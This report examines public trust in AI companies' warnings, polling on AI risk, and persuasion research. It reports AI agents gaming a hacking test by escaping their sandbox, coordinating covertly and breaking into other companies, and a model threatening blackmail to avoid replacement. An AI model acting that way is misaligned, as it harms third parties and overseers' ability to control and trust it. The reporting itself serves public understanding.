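# Public trust in AI companies' warnings, and whether disclosing a risk leads to action

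## What have AI companies said about danger?

Frontier AI companies develop and sell the most capable general AI models, and their leaders say publicly that these products could cause disaster. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The possible disasters range from attacks on computer networks to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. By contrast, tobacco companies disputed for decades that smoking causes cancer, and oil companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate change, though scientists in both of these older industries had told their employers about the harm.

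According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column from September 2026, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing by fear when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development. The column also gives a reason to listen to the warnings, which is that staff work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and so often warn about progress that outsiders cannot observe.

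Some of the warnings are older than the companies. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He founded OpenAI ten months later, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. The timing is relevant to whether he meant the warning, but not to whether he was right, whether anyone believed him or whether anyone acted.

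### Five kinds of statement

A warning here means a public statement that a technology may cause serious harm, with or without evidence. A disclosure means publishing specific information about a risk. Company statements about danger fall into five kinds, which differ mostly in how much an outsider can check.

Executives' forecasts are the least precise kind of warning. In a 38-page essay published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He didn't say in that sentence how to measure danger, so no later event could show the claim to be wrong.

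Companies also make narrower claims about what their models can do. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI said that its models, without sufficient safeguards, can find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems. Companies had made comparable claims about GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. Outsiders can test such claims if the company lets them use the model.

Companies usually publish test results in a system card, a document released with a model that also describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a much-quoted test in which the model, placed in an invented office scenario, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if he replaced it. The result describes behaviour under conditions that Anthropic set up, and other researchers can run a similar test.

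An incident report describes something that went wrong outside a test's intended limits. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI published one about its own models breaking into another company. Outside checking is strongest here because the company that was broken into has its own records.

The last kind of statement is a call for policy. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

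Forecasts and calls for policy are warnings, while test results and incident reports are disclosures. A claim about an AI system's abilities is also a disclosure if the company publishes the evidence for it.

### From the extinction statement to June 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak more freely. Time contrasted the statement with a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Elon Musk had signed that letter, but the top executives of the leading AI companies had not.

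The May signatories asked for no particular measure, as the organisers intended. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that listing thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. Keeping the statement short brought together experts who disagreed about which risks mattered and how to prevent them, and it also allowed chief executives to sign without promising to do anything.

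Anthropic was more specific in *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026 without outside signatories. There, the company described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation may then build the next one faster. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to Nolan's summary in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Anthropic argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the pace of this acceleration if it kept compounding.

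### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into its systems. (An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each one.)

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and ran them without some of the safeguards used in the public versions so that it could measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work offline and independently of one another, but they found a way onto the internet, left messages for each other on an internal OpenAI server and searched for the answers to the test. On 9 July one agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. From 11 July agents used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained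 a limited amount of private data and more credentials. No person had told them to attack either company.

The agents were cheating on a test, and some of its tasks may have been impossible to solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents already had the string of text that counted as a correct answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the intrusion did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

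Hugging Face's staff caught the intrusion first. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that it had told law enforcement. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents got in. Its investigators made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced it the next day.

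In that first post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the programmer Simon Willison based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have noticed odd behaviour on its own network before it knew who the victim was. But someone who read only the July post would have given OpenAI more credit for the detection than the timeline supports.

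In late May, before the breach, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company now says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these lapses.

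OpenAI updated its first post on 28 and 29 July, gave the talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, in which METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The outside review therefore covers the attack itself, and the account of what OpenAI's staff missed in May comes largely from OpenAI.

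### The calls to pace development

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories at launch, and the number passed 1,200 within a day. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

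The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that companies and countries compete too hard for any one of them to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a blog post by thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's count of the letter's signatories. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and not signing a letter on its first day is weak evidence of disagreement.

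Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, objected more sharply to the wording. He wrote that the public would read "address emerging risks" and think of test models that escape and hack a company, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. The blog's author agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and defended this as necessary to get so many signatures. The organisers of the 2023 statement had made a similar compromise, but this time the signatories at least named something for a government to do.

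Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He granted that it had hurt nobody and cost little, but he worried that a later swarm of agents with the same disposition and more ability might, in 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

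The deadline for that forecast falls between March and September 2027, so it can be tested in a way that Amodei's January statement could not. It depends on the assumption that developers will not fix the misbehaviour as quickly as the abilities grow, which a sceptic can fairly dispute.

He also explained why in 2023 he saw little value in a slowdown. The models of that time, he wrote, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during a slowdown. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing therefore depends on how well companies would use the delay.

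Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety promises and to report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where current law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, and he said that pacing did not mean halting model training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Anthropic was preparing to offer its shares to the public.

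Further statements came from chief executives and others. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that September with a public warning. In November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation, including audits and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In December, several companies jointly urged organisations to replace their encryption, The Straits Times reported in *‘Do not ignore this’*.

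### From statements to enforced rules

A measure is a step that changes what companies build or release, or what the law requires or forbids, so publishing a warning or a disclosure does not count as one, however alarming it is. Responses to a warning can be ranked on four levels by how hard they would be for a company to ignore.

1. **Statement.** Somebody in a position to act says that action is necessary. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, is an example: a US congressman backed the staff letter on 4 August and called for mandatory rules. No company had to do anything differently as a result.
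2. **Voluntary commitment.** A company publicly promises a measure that no law enforces, as Anthropic did with its outside evaluators. Measures that a company takes on its own initiative belong here too. OpenAI's pause in part of its model training after the July incident was a real change, but OpenAI could end it whenever it chose.
3. **Binding rule.** A law or official order imposes a duty, whether or not anyone has yet applied it. Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three of them called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all".
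4. **Enforced rule.** An authority applies a rule to a particular company, and the company changes what it does. By July 2026 Anthropic had had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan reported.

A response on a higher rung is more forceful but not necessarily better judged. Nolan said the federal restrictions of that summer came with few rules and little transparency, so a company could be on the top rung without knowing clearly what it had to do to have the restrictions lifted.

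## How far do people trust AI companies, and do they share the worry?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and most also worry that AI could endanger humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of the adults sampled had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% of the sample must have held both views, since at most 26% could have been concerned without being distrustful.

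### Trust in the companies

In the largest survey on the subject, the AI company Anthropic (2026) questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through the polling firm YouGov, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The result is unflattering to Anthropic, so the company is unlikely to have published it to improve its image. But trust was low for nearly every institution with power over AI, and the federal government was only five points ahead of the companies it would regulate.

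Other polls, which asked different questions, found somewhat higher trust. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 3% had a lot of trust in AI company leaders and 21% had some. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so it is weaker evidence about trust in frontier companies such as OpenAI.

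This distrust predates the incidents of summer 2026. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, lists an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. An institute that favours regulation commissioned the poll. Opinion was similar three years later. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September 2026, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

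For CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), YouGov asked 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 May about possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make everyday tasks simpler. Since all four motives got a majority, many respondents must have believed the companies had both selfish and generous motives. However, the poll asked only why companies promote AI, and people may see different motives behind the companies' warnings about it.

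### Worry about the technology

A Politico poll asked Americans directly about the risk of human extinction from AI. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei had called for slower development. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a serious risk, 26% a moderate one and 15% a very small one. Another 7% saw no risk, and 15% could not answer. Among respondents who leaned Republican, 61% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of those who leaned Democratic.

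In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans also said AI was developing "too fast", while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on YouGov interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted development to slow down but not stop.

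The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found milder views by asking about AI's overall effect. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. In the summer wave, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive one and 35% expected an equal mix. Answers were less divided on whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, with 68% choosing "too little" and 8% "too much".

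But people do not necessarily share the executives' fears. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Anthropic gave respondents a list of 20 harms, and a majority worried about only three: job loss (64%), becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). AI "going rogue" ranked below criminal use, surveillance and terrorism. At least a quarter of respondents worried about each harm on the list, including AI going rogue, but Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

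The public also expects slower progress in AI than experts do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI data, includes forecasts that a research group gathered from AI experts and ordinary Americans. When the two groups disagreed about future capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Yet the companies' gravest warnings depend on fast progress. Someone who worries that AI may take his job, but expects it to improve slowly, would agree with the companies in a poll that AI is a concern without sharing much of their argument.

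### Did the warnings cause the worry?

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took Politico's figures as a sign that most Americans accept what AI leaders tell them. An earlier poll makes this hard to conclude. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) reported that 61% thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% did not. That was in mid-May 2023, about two weeks before the chief executives of the leading companies signed the extinction statement. In Politico's poll of September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The questions differ too much for the two-point difference to be meaningful, but worry on this scale clearly did not require three more years of company warnings. Some of the people building AI were already warning about it by May 2023, so they may have contributed to the worry even then.

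Opinion also moved little during 2026, at least on the broad questions. In March, Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, based on a sample of 1,397 adults. The Quinnipiac University Poll put the share at 53% in September, after the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, which is within the poll's three-point margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no significant change between its two waves in the share who expected a negative impact, but its interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

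In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But a single poll cannot show where people's beliefs came from. A 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, whom the Associated Press interviewed about its October poll, attributed people's fear to the film *The Terminator* and said his own main concern was losing his job. To find out what company warnings add, researchers would need an experiment that shows the warnings to some people and not to others.

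### Why distrust and belief fit together

Believing a company's warning means accepting one claim, which people can do without trusting the company to make good decisions even when safety costs it money. If the manager of a chemical plant tells the neighbours that one of his tanks may explode, they can believe him and move their children out of the house, and still want somebody else to inspect the tank. His warning may even be their main reason for wanting an inspector, since he has told them the plant is dangerous.

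The same reasoning applies to AI. If executives say their product might kill everyone and keep building it, a person who believes them has good grounds for not leaving the decisions to them. Distrust can also lead to worry, since someone who already thinks the executives are reckless will expect a disaster whatever they say. Both people distrust the companies and worry about AI, but the warning affected only the first.

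In the Politico survey, about half of respondents said that AI executives sincerely believe their warnings that the technology could eventually destroy humanity, while 26% called such statements a marketing strategy to make AI products look more powerful or important. These figures come from a report on the poll in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. The remaining quarter or so gave neither answer.

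This result is surprisingly charitable, given that 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll distrust AI company leaders. If the two samples represent the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans think the executives mean what they say and distrust them anyway. It also follows that only a minority of the distrustful can regard the talk of extinction as a sales pitch, because nearly three times as many people distrust the leaders as hold that view. Most of the distrust must have other causes, such as doubts about the companies' judgement or about whose interests they will put first.

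Politico's question is only about whether executives are sincere. Neither answer shows whether a respondent thinks the danger is real, because an executive can be sincere but wrong, or can cite a real danger to sell a product. These pollsters also didn't ask people how much a company's warning had changed their own estimate of the risk, which would be the most direct measure of whether they believed the warning.

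*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 adults, conducted on 18 August by Just Capital, an American organisation that ranks companies by public expectations. In the survey, 51% said a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18% said it would do so a lot. Among those who thought a pause would make no difference, 43% said it would not change their distrust of AI. People are not very good at predicting their own feelings, so these figures are a rough guide to how an actual pause would affect trust.

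### How the question shapes the answer

American support for slowing AI down ranges from about a fifth to more than three quarters, depending on the question. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an American AI policy research and polling group, put two versions of the choice to the same sample of likely voters. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Many voters wanted some kind of rule, and chose the ban when it was the only one available.

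The polls below were also taken at different times, but the choice each one offered respondents probably explains more of the variation in results. The Politico figures are from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

| Poll | Fieldwork and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with YouGov | Nov–Dec 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Slowing AI for safety, as one of three picks from a list of actions | 27% picked it |
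| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Just Capital | 18 August 2026, 1,000 adults | Support or oppose pausing or slowing AI so that each release gets a more careful evaluation | 72% support |
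| Politico, reported by The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos, reported by The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Slowing down is a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

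Leaving out a middle option has a similar effect. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said more harm. Gallup asked about society and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. In that poll, 52% chose the middle option and 39% said more harm. The public could have held the same opinions in both polls.

People respond more mildly to moral questions about AI than to questions about its danger, and those who fear AI and want rules for it often want the technology too. In a national survey from July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and about 36% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

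Sponsors affect results mainly by choosing the questions. In a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 pause letter, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Respondents could think this and still expect companies to use proper safeguards, so the figure does not mean that half the country expects significant harm. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, 86% agreed. The question included no drawback or mechanism, so it's hard to think of a reason to disagree.

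Commercial sponsors can do the same. A survey that Ipsos ran with Google in many countries asked people to choose between fostering advances in science and medicine through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. According to Stanford HAI, 58% chose the first and 41% the second. Regulation sounds quite different when it is described as protecting industries rather than people. When Reuters/Ipsos asked Americans to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, 73% chose safety.

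Advocacy polls still have some value. The AI Policy Institute published its full wording and attached objections to most of its policy options, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. Pollsters without a stake in AI policy also find majorities on the same side. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The direction of opinion is therefore well established, but any single percentage depends heavily on how the question was asked.

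### Who answers online polls

Many of these surveys use opt-in panels of people who signed up to answer questions online, often for a small reward. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for other ways in which volunteers differ from everyone else, and they may well differ in their attitudes to technology. Nor can it correct for people who click through a survey without much thought. The Annenberg Public Policy Center used a probability-based panel, whose organisers invite people at random, so its results should count for more even though its sample is small.

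Surveys disagree about whether younger or older people are more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's opt-in sample, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In Annenberg's sample, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Gallup and the Associated Press poll also found young people more negative. The questions were not identical, but the agreement among these three surveys suggests that the institute's sample of young people was unusual.

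The surveys also disagree about heavy users. Anthropic found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did and were much less inclined to slow or stop development. Annenberg's heavy users were also more positive about AI. But Just Capital found that daily users were the strongest supporters of a pause, at 78%. They were also more likely than other people to call every listed downside of a pause a major problem, and to say that a pause would increase their trust. They may know AI well and have strong views about it, but careless respondents also give strong answers to everything. Because of this, and because the sample was not random, Just Capital's headline finding about daily users needs to be confirmed by a second survey.

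### Other countries

Nearly all the evidence on trust in AI companies is American. Among the international surveys in the Stanford report, the only question about trusting companies was whether firms that use AI would protect personal data, which has little to do with warnings of disaster. Little is therefore known about how people in other countries react to the companies' warnings, even though they would bear the risk too.

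In spring 2025 Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and on average 54% did. Stanford HAI reports 81% for Singapore, 76% for Indonesia, 39% for Great Britain and 31% for the United States, the lowest of all. The Pew Research Center asked Americans a similar question that spring, about regulating AI effectively, and 44% trusted their government to do so, which makes the exact American figure doubtful. Still, Americans who would like to take decisions away from AI companies don't have much faith in the government to make them instead, and Anthropic's ranking of institutions shows the same thing.

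Attitudes to AI itself vary just as widely. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products in 2025, and fewer than half of respondents there were nervous about them. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous. Globally, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% were nervous about them, so a good many people must have felt both ways.

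### Concern and priority

Many people can worry about AI without giving it much weight when they vote. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) pointed out in *NEW POLL* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. They made up about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

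Perhaps these voters don't quite believe their own answer, or they expect the end to come long after the next election. They may also see no candidate who would do anything about it. In the October poll by the Associated Press, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. The Argument ran its poll before the Hugging Face incident, so the 6% may have grown since.

Most of the other polls let people support things without giving anything up. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press that keeping AI under human control was highly important, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most said it of the economy and the environment. When Anthropic made people choose three actions from a list, 27% chose slowing development, compared with 47% for legal liability for the companies and 44% for putting safety before growth. The American research firm Engagious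 found in its first round of research that people backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026).

The biggest shift in the Annenberg surveys was in opposition to new data centres in the respondents' own area, which rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. Their expectations of AI's impact on the country hardly changed over the same period. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported in May that the backlash against AI was already showing signs of slowing the industry.

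## Why do people discount a warning from the company that makes the product?

Many people discount an AI company's warning about its own product, meaning that they give the claim less weight because of who makes it. In the Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans called the talk of destruction a marketing strategy. Yet psychologists have found that people usually put more trust in speakers who seem to be arguing against their own interest, as a company does when it calls its product dangerous. By that reasoning, a warning from an AI company should carry more weight than the same warning from a university.

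### Speaking against one's own interest

In the best-known experiment on how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasion, published in 1966, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read a newspaper interview in which a man argued that the courts should have either more power or less. Some students read that he was a convicted criminal, and others that he was a respected public official. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones. The usual explanation, given in Rozenberg Quarterly's psychology textbook *Being Human*, is that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

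In 1978 Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners suspect. Their subjects, who started out neutral, read about a town in the American West whose main employer had to change how it disposed of waste. Changing quickly could ruin the company financially, while changing slowly could permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. In some versions he had sided with industry in the past, and in others with environmentalists. His audience was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

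*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports that a pro-environment speech persuaded more people when it went against what they expected of the speaker. When it matched their expectations because he had always sided with environmentalists, they thought him sincere but suspected knowledge bias, which is a skewed view of the truth caused by a speaker's position or background. When it matched because he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they thought him insincere and suspected reporting bias, which is when a speaker knows the truth but has a reason not to tell it.

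Speakers who argue the position people expect of them may not lose much influence. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which such a speaker seemed slightly less credible to listeners than one they knew nothing about, but was just as persuasive. If the same holds for AI companies, a warning that looks self-serving gets no extra trust for candour, but is about as persuasive as a warning from a stranger.

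Wood's thesis concerned a possible limit to the bonus. According to social judgment theory, people reject a message that is too far from their own opinion. She therefore predicted that listeners would attribute an extreme position to bias even when it went against the speaker's apparent interest, because they would not accept that the facts could have led him to it. A warning of human extinction is about as extreme as a claim can be. Someone who knows AI as a program that drafts emails may think it likelier that the company has panicked, or is selling something, than that it is right.

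### When danger sells

The bonus also depends on what listeners think the speaker's interest is. It is obvious that criminals dislike strict courts, but much less obvious whether an AI company gains or loses by frightening people. Like an explosives manufacturer, an AI company can sometimes advertise how dangerous its product is, because the ability that makes a model dangerous is often the ability that customers pay for. For example, a model that can break into computer networks can also help a bank find the security holes in its own.

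Some of the loudest accusations that these warnings are self-serving come from within the industry. In his letter *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, blames leading AI companies for hyping danger to make their technology "seem extraordinarily powerful", for instance by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He also warns his colleagues against fearmongering to win laws that hold back competing products such as open-source models. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" right after Anthropic unveiled a model that it considered too powerful to offer to more than a few partners. Altman then used the phrase "fear-based marketing" about Anthropic.

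Ng's point about competing products is an accusation of attempted regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to their own advantage. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, made a similar point in August 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes him as arguing that regulation often results from rich industry groups persuading governments to write the rules they want. Amodei responded to this kind of criticism by saying that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

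People who accept either accusation will discount a company's warning, as Eagly's subjects discounted a pro-river speech given to environmentalists. In both cases, listeners expect the speaker to say the same thing whether or not it is true, so they learn little from it.

### Sincere but mistaken

People can also discount a warning from an executive they consider honest. Those who think superhuman AI is near and important are more likely than others to build it, and they then work among colleagues who agree. Ng describes his own surroundings in Silicon Valley as a bubble of AI enthusiasts. An outsider might reasonably wonder whether people in such a bubble overestimate what AI can do, and therefore how much harm it can do. This perceived knowledge bias may explain why about half of Politico's respondents could call the executives sincere without necessarily sharing their fears.

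Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) found, in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, that a source's bias affected people's judgments more when the source was an expert. In five experiments, people estimated the value of used cars from the published book value, estimates by sources who had examined the car, or both. The sources differed in how much they knew about cars, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral.

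Birnbaum and Stegner explain this with a model in which listeners average the available estimates, giving more weight to experts, but first correct each estimate for bias. Suppose that a car's book value is $4,000 and that a friend of the seller puts it at $5,000. The buyer takes off $400 for the friendship. If the friend is a mechanic and his opinion gets three quarters of the weight, the buyer ends up at $4,450, compared with $4,750 for a neutral mechanic. If the friend knows little about cars and gets a quarter of the weight, the figures are $4,150 and $4,250. The same suspicion costs the mechanic $300 and the amateur $100. (These numbers are invented.)

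AI companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone else, much as a mechanic advising a buyer knows more than an amateur. People therefore have good reason to listen to them, which is why doubts about their motives make a large difference. But a distrusted mechanic still changes the buyer's estimate more than a distrusted amateur does.

### What people know about persuasion

People learn from years of advertising how sellers try to influence them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argued that earlier theories of persuasion had ignored this knowledge, and described how people develop it and use it to cope with sales attempts. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as consumers' understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals. It also includes opinions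 about whether a tactic works and is fair.

Once people recognise a message as a tactic, they interpret it differently. A traveller who has seen "only two rooms left at this price" on every hotel listing stops reading it as information about rooms. Similarly, someone who has heard AI warnings described as fear-based marketing can apply that label to the next warning before reading it, even if it comes with good evidence. This saves effort, but it is a poor way to judge whether a warning is true, because people can apply the label just as easily to true warnings as to false ones.

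People don't always look for a motive behind a company's warning. According to the lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. A journalist who writes about an AI company every week will therefore almost certainly ask what it gains from warning about extinction, but a commuter skimming the headline may not.

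### How bad news affects trust

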